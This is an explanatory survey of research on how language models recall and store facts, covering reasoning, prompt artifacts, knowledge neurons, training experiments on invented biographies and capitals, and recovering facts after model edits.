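Reasoning already recovers many encoded facts, which is surprising because nobody needs to work out a birthplace step by step. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made the answers of models trained to reason more consistently right. The main explanation for these models therefore can't be that reasoning makes answers more varied, and so makes it more likely that one of them is right. The pattern was different for the Gemma3 models, which had no such training and reasoned only because they were prompted to. Reasoning made them more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts, but less likely to be right nearly every time.

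Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had encoded, but at most 20 percent of those they had not. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models recall facts rather than infer them from other facts, though a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested how reasoning helps recall. They took up to 100 answers to each question from models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Switching reasoning on raised the share of questions with at least one right answer for every model and dataset they tried, and in some cases nearly doubled it. Questions labelled as complex did not benefit more than simple ones.

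One experiment replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original reasoning. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without reasoning to 26.2 percent on a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the extra text must let the model do useful computation even though it has no relevant content. Adding more text helped only up to a point, and on SimpleQA accuracy fell beyond about 2,000 tokens.

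Ordinary reasoning reached 27.9 and 56.9 percent on nearly the same questions, so meaningless text produced most of the improvement for a single answer. It fell further behind ordinary reasoning when Gekhman and colleagues counted whether any of many answers was right, so they also looked at whether the content of the reasoning helped.

Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning switched off. This worked better than adding meaningless text of similar length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed all ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. It also answered correctly when given only the facts about the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler text instead. Gekhman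 and colleagues call this effect factual priming, since recalling related facts seems to make the answer easier to recall.

The related facts in the model's reasoning can also be false. On the cleaned-up SimpleQA, answers were right 41.4 percent of the time when every fact was true and 26.4 percent when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question. Keeping only reasoning whose facts were all true would have raised accuracy from 27.9 to 31.3 percent, but checking the facts requires a separate model with web search.

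Models don't necessarily reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) that telling reasoning models to think step by step improved their recall, although the models don't need this instruction for mathematics or coding. Reinforcement learning on factual questions also helped. Zhao and colleagues compared models before and after training to follow instructions and found that this training can make recall worse.

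Rephrasing may work in some of the same ways as reasoning. A longer question gives the model more text to process before it answers, and replacing Turing's name with "the father of computing" could bring up facts about him that make his birthplace easier to recall. A fair test should therefore include the original question padded with filler to the length of the new one. It should also be run with reasoning switched on, because reasoning may already recover the facts that rephrasing would add.

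### When the prompt supplies the answer

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and credit a model with a fact that came from the prompt. Sok and colleagues' prompts clearly helped the model, since they supplied the first token of the right answer, but ordinary wordings can also favour certain answers. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested the larger BERT model on a second version of Petroni and colleagues' test, in which each possible object of a relation was the right answer equally often. BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4 to 16.5 percent. On average, the five most common right answers for each relation now covered only 8 percent of the questions, but the five answers BERT gave most often still covered 52 percent.

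Cao and colleagues then hid the subject of each query, so that BERT had to predict, for example, where an unnamed person was born. In more than half of the relations, its predictions had a correlation above 0.6 with those it made when the subjects were included. The wording alone therefore accounted for much of what BERT predicted.

This casts doubt on some of the gains from better wordings. Cao and colleagues compared handwritten prompts with ones that Jiang and colleagues had mined from Wikipedia:

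| Relation | Handwritten wording | Right (%) | Mined wording | Right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | x is y citizen | 0.0 | x returned to y | 43.6 |
| Place of work | x used to work in y | 11.0 | x was born in y | 40.3 |
| Kind of thing | x is a y | 30.2 | x is a small y | 52.6 |

The prompt that scores best for finding where someone worked is about where they were born. It scores well because BERT tends to complete it with cities that happen to be common answers in the test, so counting the extra right answers as recovered facts would be very misleading.

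Worked examples can raise scores for a similar reason. Adding ten of them to each prompt raised BERT's accuracy from 30.4 to 36.2 percent, mainly by showing it what type of answer to give, such as a city. They did little to help BERT choose the right answer of that type. Among objects of the right type, the correct one moved up the ranking in 33 percent of cases, moved down in 31 percent and stayed where it was in the rest.

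A passage can reveal an answer without containing it. Cao and colleagues put a retrieved passage before each question and hid the right answer wherever it appeared. BERT's accuracy still rose from 30.4 percent without a passage to 35.7 percent with one, and most of the gain came from passages where it could work out the hidden word from the rest of the text. WikiProfile's encoding test could have the same weakness. The related facts in *Thinking to Recall* may also narrow down the answer, but the model generates them itself, so they add no outside information.

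The problem is worse when a program tunes the wording using known answers. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, developed OptiPrompt, which replaces the words of a prompt with numerical vectors and adjusts them until the model answers a set of training questions well. It raised the smaller BERT's accuracy from 31.1 percent with handwritten prompts to 48.6 percent. To find out whether the extra facts came from BERT, they also tuned prompts for a copy with random parameters. The copy still gave some right answers, which can only have come from the tuning because the copy had learned nothing.

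A prompt can exploit patterns in the training questions. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, produced a prompt for the relation "position held" that included the words "explorers voting municipal" and made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. Zhong and colleagues therefore labeled facts as easy if simple controls could predict them from the training data, and separated these from the rest.

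| Source of the prompts | Easy facts right (%) | Hard facts right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Most of the improvement is on the easy facts. OptiPrompt still gained almost 9 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence of recall. Zhong and colleagues caution, though, that a subtler pattern in the training data might predict some of the hard facts too.

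LMCRAWL's paraphrases are less exposed to this problem, because the model wrote them without seeing any answers and nobody tuned them. They can still lead the model to give a common answer whoever the question names, which a researcher can check by shuffling the answers. Suppose a new wording produces the right birthplace for 30 of 100 people about whom the model had first replied "Don't know". The researcher reassigns the 100 answers to the people at random and counts how many are right. If the model answered "London" every time, 30 will still be right, and the wording has recovered nothing about any particular person. If only 5 are right after shuffling, then about 25 of the original right answers depend on which person the question named. Some of those could still be guesses from the names, which the researcher would have to test separately with invented people.

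## Is a fact stored once, or separately for each way of asking?

When a second phrasing recovers a fact that the first missed, it isn't clear how the model stored the fact. It may hold a single link between Turing and London that many phrasings can use, or it may have learned "Turing was born in London" and "Turing's birthplace is London" as two unrelated facts. The table gives these two hypotheses and one in between, with what each predicts.

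| Hypothesis | Why one phrasing fails | If researchers damage what one phrasing relies on | If a model learns a new fact in one phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record with many routes | Its route to the record is blocked, or the model never learned it | Damage to the record removes the answer everywhere, but damage to a route affects only some phrasings | Any phrasing with a working route can recall it |
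| Separate records | That phrasing has no record | Other phrasings still work | Other phrasings fail until the model learns the fact in them too |
| Partly shared records | Too little of the record is shared | Other phrasings get worse but may survive | Similar phrasings can recall it and distant ones can't |

How a fact is stored affects how to interpret conflicting answers. A model might output "London" for one phrasing of a question and "Manchester" for another. If it stores the fact once, retrieval failed for at least one phrasing. If it stores the fact separately for each phrasing, it may have learned two different answers, and neither better represents what it learned.

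### How a model gets from a name to an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a long list of numbers and revise that list in a series of layers. The list for one token at one layer is its hidden state. Each layer changes it by adding two terms:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$. The attention term $a_i^{\ell}$ brings in information from that token and earlier ones. The term $m_i^{\ell}$ comes from the layer's MLP, which works on each token separately. The model predicts the next word from the final hidden state at the last position.

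Two of the researchers behind LMCRAWL, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson, later worked with others to trace how a fact moves through this system. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which have 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, on about 1,200 facts that each model stated correctly. For a query such as "Beats Music is owned by", to which the answer is Apple, they found three steps:

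1. Information about the subject gathers at the last token of its name, mainly through the early MLP layers. For "Joe Montana", the words that best matched GPT-J's hidden state included "NFL" and "quarterback".
2. Information about the relation moves to the last position in the query.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract the object from the subject's hidden state.

They established the order by stopping the last position from attending to particular words. Cutting it off from the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent, while cutting it off from the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, at earlier layers. To find where the information about the subject comes from, they switched off ten consecutive MLP layers. Normally, close to half of the 50 words that best matched the subject's hidden state also appeared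 in Wikipedia passages about that subject. Without the early MLP layers, that share fell by about 88 percent.

In the last step, attention selects the object from many candidates. When attention extracted the object, it moved it to the top from an average rank of only about 1,000th among the words matching the subject's hidden state. Geva and colleagues saw this happen in 68 percent of GPT-2's predictions, so in about a third the answer must have emerged in some other way. Some of the predictions they traced were probably guesses, because the 1,209 facts in the GPT-2 sample are apparently the same ones of which Saynova and colleagues judged 42 percent to rest on surface cues.

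Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* The early MLP layers mattered most in the GPT and Llama families, but early attention contributed more in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen tests gave partly conflicting results, and each experiment used only 100 facts, so the location of the first step is less certain than the general sequence.

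### Where each kind of paraphrase could act

Renaming the subject changes the tokens at which the model gathers information about it. The model may gather less about Turing from "A. M. Turing" than from "Alan Turing", or it may gather information about somebody else. If so, the later steps have nothing useful to extract, however well the question phrases the relation.

Rewording the relation can change what information reaches the last position, and so what attention selects when it extracts the object. It can also change the answer independently of the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found attention heads (units within an attention layer) that attend mostly to the relation's words and promote typical answers for that relation, whoever the subject is. A wording that activates these heads more strongly could make a common birthplace such as London the top answer for anyone. The effect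 looked weaker in larger models, though that finding was preliminary.

LMCRAWL's queries put the subject first, as in "Alan Turing # place of birth". A model that processes text from left to right computes the hidden states for "Alan Turing" without using anything that comes later, so they are the same if the relation is written as "birthplace" instead. When a relation paraphrase recovered a fact, the failed and successful queries therefore had the same hidden states at the name and differed only afterwards. This fits the model storing the fact once and reaching it by several routes, but doesn't prove it, since the layers that process the relation could hold their own records. In a question such as "Where was Alan Turing born?", some of the relation's words come before the name, so they can affect the hidden states at the name as well as later processing.

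It is harder to tell how facts are stored across different names for the same subject. A model could process two names differently at first and then retrieve the same information, or it could store the information separately for each name. In RedirectQA, Nishida and colleagues found that more mentions of an entity under its other names helped recall, which suggests that the names share some stored information.

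### Do different wordings use different neurons?

A more direct approach is to look for the parts of the model that produce a fact and check whether they stay the same when the wording changes. In 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues proposed that a few "knowledge neurons", individual units in the MLP layers, store each fact. To find them, they raised a neuron's activity gradually from zero to its normal level and added up the effect on the probability of the right answer:

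$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha$$

$\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activity and $P$ is the probability of the right answer. Neurons with a high enough score count as knowledge neurons for that query.

If these neurons store the fact, the method should find roughly the same ones for every wording of a question. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, checked this with ParaRel, the collection of relation wordings that Elazar and colleagues built. They used 27,610 facts, three models and three versions of the search method. If $N_i$ is the set of knowledge neurons for wording $i$, and a fact has $k$ wordings, their overlap score is

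$$CS = \frac{\left|\{\, n : n \text{ is in more than one } N_i \,\}\right|}{\left|\bigcup_{i=1}^{k} N_i\right|}$$

A fact counted as inconsistent if it scored below 0.1. In LLaMA3-8b, 77 percent of facts were inconsistent under all three search methods.

Chen and colleagues then erased the neurons for one wording by setting their weights to zero, and asked about the fact again in that wording and in others. The table gives the share of queries that each model got wrong after the erasure.

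| Model | Inconsistent facts, by all three methods (%) | Inconsistent: same wording wrong | Inconsistent: other wordings wrong | Consistent: same wording wrong | Consistent: other wordings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 42 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LLaMA2-7b | 55 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| LLaMA3-8b | 77 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

In LLaMA3-8b, the damage carried over completely to other wordings for consistent facts (0.30) but hardly at all for inconsistent ones (0.04). Chen and colleagues conclude that, for most facts, the neurons are tied to the query rather than the fact, and that attention selects the right ones for each query. They call this query localization. On its face, it supports the view that a fact is stored separately for each way of asking.

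However, LLaMA3-8b still answered correctly about two thirds of the time after a query's own neurons were erased, so it can usually state the fact without those neurons.

### How much the overlap score can tell us

The score can be low even when every wording relies on the same neurons. Suppose a search lists 15 neurons for each of nine wordings, with five that are the same every time and ten found only for that wording. The nine lists contain 95 different neurons, and only five appear more than once, so the score is 0.05 and the fact counts as inconsistent. With two of those wordings, the score would be 5 out of 25, or 0.2, and the same fact would count as consistent. The ten extra neurons could be errors in the search, or they could process the wording itself.

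The cut-off also makes the two groups sound more different than they are. In LLaMA3-8b, even the facts classed as consistent scored only 0.16 to 0.19 on average, depending on the search method. At a cut-off of 0.3, most facts would count as inconsistent.

Chen and colleagues report a very strong statistical difference between the groups, with a *t* value of at least 105 for LLaMA3-8b. But they formed the groups by overlap score and then tested whether the groups differed in overlap score. Dividing any crowd at 170 centimetres would likewise produce two groups that differ in height, so the result can't show whether there are two kinds of fact.

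The overlap score needs a baseline, meaning the overlap we would see if only something irrelevant had changed. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides one for a different task, in which models rate sentences. It traced the connections a model relies on, then reworded the instructions and traced them again. In one case, the two sets overlapped by 75 percent, while tracing the same prompt on two halves of the data gave an overlap of only 65 to 70 percent. The rewording therefore changed the traced connections no more than a new batch of examples would.

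For knowledge neurons, a good baseline would compare different facts in the same wording. If "Alan Turing was born in" and "Marie Curie was born in" share more neurons than two wordings about Turing do, the search is mostly finding neurons for the wording. *Darkness Visible* (2026) found something close to this when it applied Dai's method to 20 prompts with answers as different as Paris, Jupiter and Au (gold). In the layer it examined, an average of 7.3 of the top 20 neurons for each prompt came from one group of 27, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. Neurons that stored individual facts should have differed from prompt to prompt.

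In that study, switching off the top 20 neurons also raised the probability of the right answer, by an average of 8 percentage points. The paper concludes that these neurons direct information rather than store it. That may not hold for every model and layer, because Chen and colleagues saw some answers disappear when they erased neurons. But both results are easier to explain if many "knowledge neurons" are part of the path that information takes through the model.

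*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reached a related conclusion by studying grammar. The same search, applied to BERT, found one neuron shared by "this" and "that" and another shared by "these" and "those". It located the difference between singular and plural as readily as it located facts. Niu and colleagues argue that the MLP layers store patterns for producing words, and that these patterns don't count as knowledge. When they changed a fact with a well-known editing method, the change often failed to carry over to synonyms or the reversed statement. For example, an edit that makes a model name Rome as the capital of Canada should also make it name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome.

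Some of these objections don't apply to the erasure results, because a neuron that matters under one wording and not under another is a real difference inside the model. But damage to a route would produce the same pattern as damage to a separate record, so we can't tell which occurred from the contrast between 0.04 and 0.30. Redundancy could also produce it. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) found pairs of neurons where suppressing either one had little effect, but suppressing both sharply lowered the probability of the answer. If a record has spare copies of this kind, erasing the copy that one wording uses would leave the other copies working.

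The best evidence against fully separate records comes from Chen and colleagues' own remedy. They scored each neuron by its average importance across all the wordings of a fact, minus a penalty for varying between them, and erased the highest-scoring neurons. For the inconsistent facts in LLaMA3-8b, the share of other wordings that the model got wrong rose from 4 percent to 30 percent. The model still gave its usual answers to 88 percent of unrelated questions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose only 9 percent. Erasing every neuron on any of the lists raised the share of wrong answers to 40 percent, but changed half of the unrelated answers and doubled the perplexity.

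So even these facts depend on some neurons that matter under many wordings, which a model with wholly separate records shouldn't have. *Query Circuits* (2025) found a similar common core in another task, working out who receives something in a sentence. It traced 500 connections for each rewording of a query, and 66 appeared every time, at most 13 percent of all the connections involved. The paper takes this overlap as a sign of a shared mechanism, but Chen and colleagues take similarly small overlaps as a sign of separate ones, so overlap figures alone are compatible with both interpretations.

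### Facts tied to the text they came from

Training experiments avoid the problem of locating a fact, because researchers control how it appears in the training data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on short biographies covering these six facts, then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half.

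When each person had a single biography, with the facts always in the same order, the models learned the text almost perfectly. Given the biography up to a fact, they predicted the fact's first token more than 99 percent of the time. But a model correctly answered only 9.7 percent of questions about people whose questions it had not seen. A larger model and many more passes through the text didn't solve the problem.

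| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five in different wordings, facts in the same order | 41 |
| Five in the same wording, facts in shuffled order | 70 |
| Five in different wordings, facts in shuffled order | 96.6 |

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a simple classifier to predict each fact from the models' hidden states at various points in the biography. For models trained on one biography per person, the classifier could hardly predict the employer until just before the text named it. For models trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, it could predict all six facts almost perfectly soon after the person's name.

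The single-biography model had therefore learned something more like "the person with this name, born on this date in this city, who studied this subject at this university, works for Meta" than a link between the person and the employer. Birth dates were an exception because they always came straight after the name, and the model answered 33 percent of questions about them correctly.

Whether a model has one record of a fact or several depends partly on its training text. Facts that appear in many wordings and orders tend to become attached to the name, so many phrasings of a question can retrieve them, while a fact that appears in one fixed passage may stay attached to that passage. This would help explain why the models in Calderon and colleagues' study had more trouble recalling rare facts than common ones, even when they had encoded them. It also limits what rephrasing can recover, since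 a reworded question about the employer wouldn't supply the date, city and university that the record depends on. Having the model complete the original passage could still recover the fact.

Training examples about some people can also improve how a model stores facts about others. When Allen-Zhu and Li included varied biographies for only some of the people, whom they called celebrities, the models also answered many more questions about everyone else. Mixing questions about half the people into the original training, instead of adding them afterwards, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6 percent with one biography each. A real model, trained on a lot of varied text and many questions, should do much better than the one that scored 9.7 percent.

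### Can a model learn a way of answering before it learns the fact?

In all these experiments, the wording of the facts and how well the model learned them changed together. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated the two by training Pythia 410M in two stages on invented countries and capitals.

In the first stage, Jang and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B." They trained another copy on the same facts in five forms, including statements, questions and entries such as "Capital of A: B." In the second stage, they trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. They then asked for 300 of the new capitals in several ways and averaged the results over eight training runs.

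| Request | Practice with statements only (%) | Practice with five forms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5 | 80.1 |
| X's capital is | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| X capital: | 0.0 | 22.7 |
| The capital of X: | 2.4 | 99.3 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Both copies had learned the new facts equally well in statement form. When prompted with a list item, "- Capital of X:", one copy named the capital 97.7 percent of the time and the other never did. Neither had seen any fact in that form. Even with four times as much training on the new facts, the second copy never named the capital.

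The copy that succeeded had learned how to answer this kind of request before it was trained on the facts. The practice examples didn't have to be true or on the same topic. Practice that paired each country with another country's capital raised the score on the list form from zero to 63.9 percent, and practice with currencies raised it to 90.0 percent.

This is strong evidence against separate records for each phrasing. The new capitals never appeared in a list in the successful copy's training, so it could not have formed a list record and must have used what it learned from the statements. Calling the form "unseen" slightly overstates how new it was, because "- Capital of X:" differs from a practised form only by a dash. The two requests in the table that shared no pair of adjacent tokens with any practised form, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved much less. A model seems to need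 practice with something fairly close to each way of asking.

### Opening the route

Jang and colleagues next looked for what stopped the other copy from answering. They gave it the list request but replaced the hidden state at the last position, just before the answer, with the one the same model produced for "The capital of X is". Accuracy on the list request rose from 0 to 96.3 percent. Putting the list request's hidden state into the statement cut accuracy from 99.7 to 2.3 percent. Making the swap at the country's name had no effect, which suggests that the list request did not fail for lack of information about the country.

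The new hidden state might simply have carried the answer with it. To rule this out, they took it from requests about other things.

| Source of the replacement hidden state | List requests answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| The same country's capital | 96.3 |
| Another country's capital | 95.1 |
| A currency | 94.6 |
| A population | 92.8 |
| "The weather today is" | 73.4 |
| Random numbers of the same overall size | 0.0 |

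A hidden state from a question about currencies can't contain the capital of X, so the capital must already have been in the model, which needed only a signal to produce it. Much of that signal was the same for every fact. Jang and colleagues averaged the difference in hidden states between prompts ending in "is" and prompts ending in a colon, using the neutral wording "The value of X". Adding this single average to the hidden state raised accuracy on the list request to 92.1 percent.

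An ordinary paraphrase of the relation did just as well. Changing one token, from "- Capital of X:" to "- Capital of X is", raised accuracy from 0 to 94.8 percent in a setting where we know exactly what the model learned. In this model, the end of the request mattered far more than the rest. Adding an unrelated 30-token passage at the start made hardly any difference.

The swap alone doesn't show that the fact is stored only once, because it may have turned the list request into a statement and so given access to a separate record for statements. Together, the swap and the copy that had practised five forms favour a single record that the list request couldn't reach, because in that copy the same training on statements was enough for a list request to work without any swap.

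However, the stored fact isn't entirely independent of how it is requested. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues trained the model on the usual statements but pushed its hidden state before each answer towards the state that other request forms produce. They then tested the model without the push. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3 percent, compared with 2.4 percent after ordinary training and 10.0 percent after training with random pushes. The model apparently ties an answer to the hidden state it was in when it learned that answer, so a later request works if it produces a similar enough state.

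Word order may matter too. In a wider test of 16 requests, the three that put the country before the relation ("X's capital is", "X's capital city is" and "For X, the capital is") all scored below 4 percent without practice. Jang and colleagues explain low scores by how few of a request's final words match the training sentence, and few did in these three. But the training sentence also put "capital of" before the country's name, so the model may have linked the answer to the name as it appears after those words. These three results don't show which explanation is right.

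It's unclear how much of this applies to the models people use. The four models tested had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and they learned invented facts from one sentence pattern during extra training. Even at this size, a model's earlier training made a difference. After practice with statements only, Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 60.3 percent of list requests, while Pythia 410M answered none. A current assistant has been trained on many lists, questions and tables, so a colon in the prompt is unlikely to stop it from recalling a well-known capital. Less common wordings might still do so, especially for facts that appeared only a few times in its training data.

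The experiment also used only one name for each country, so it did not test subject paraphrasing, but the same design could. Researchers could teach a model that two invented names belong to one person, teach it new facts under only one of them, and ask for those facts under the other. One group of models would first train on other people who have two names. If that training made the new facts available under both names, it would suggest that different names, too, can lead to one record. If the swap then worked at the name but not at the last position, that would place the block in the first step of recall.

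### Bringing back facts that an edit replaced

Model editing is another way to test whether a fact is missing from a model or is stored but not retrieved by a particular prompt. An edit changes some of the model's parameters so that it gives a new answer to a particular question, for example "midfielder" instead of "quarterback" for a player's position. If the edit overwrites the old fact, no change to the prompt should bring it back.

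Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, found that adding a single prefix to queries usually restores a model's original answers after its facts have been edited. They applied five editing methods to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, after which the models gave the new answer for 85 to 97 percent of the test facts. They then trained a prefix of 16 vectors, which take the place of words, on 1,000 edited facts until the model tended to give its old answers. On 1,000 other edited facts, the same prefix restored the model's original top prediction 80 percent of the time. A version made of ordinary text tokens, which anyone could type into a prompt, restored 49 percent.

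Baser and colleagues used the same prefix for every fact and did not train it on the test facts, so it couldn't contain their individual answers. The prefix also changed none of the models' parameters. It reduced the measured effect of one kind of edit inside the models by 64 to 87 percent, and the old answer regained its probability in the same late layers where it normally emerges. But the edit's effect shrank about as much for facts whose old answers didn't return, so weakening the edit can't fully explain the recovery.

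The recovery of the old answer by adding a prefix after an edit is equally consistent with two explanations. The edit may have blocked or diverted the route to a record and left the record in place, or it may have overwritten one copy of the fact while the prefix led the model to another. Baser and colleagues caution that recovering the old answer doesn't prove that the model still holds the fact intact in any particular place.

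They also tried the prefixes on the original, unedited models, which is closer to recovering a fact by rephrasing. Averaged over the three models and the prefixes from all five editing methods, the share of factual prompts answered correctly, as judged by a language model, rose from 35.8 to 55.1 percent. Some of this gain probably comes from a change of format. Under a stricter rule, which required the text to begin with the expected answer, the score rose much more, from 21.1 to 50.9 percent, so the prefix also made the models more likely to start with the answer. The prefix may also have learned which answers are common for a relation, as OptiPrompt did. Zhong and colleagues' control with random parameters would show how much that contributed.
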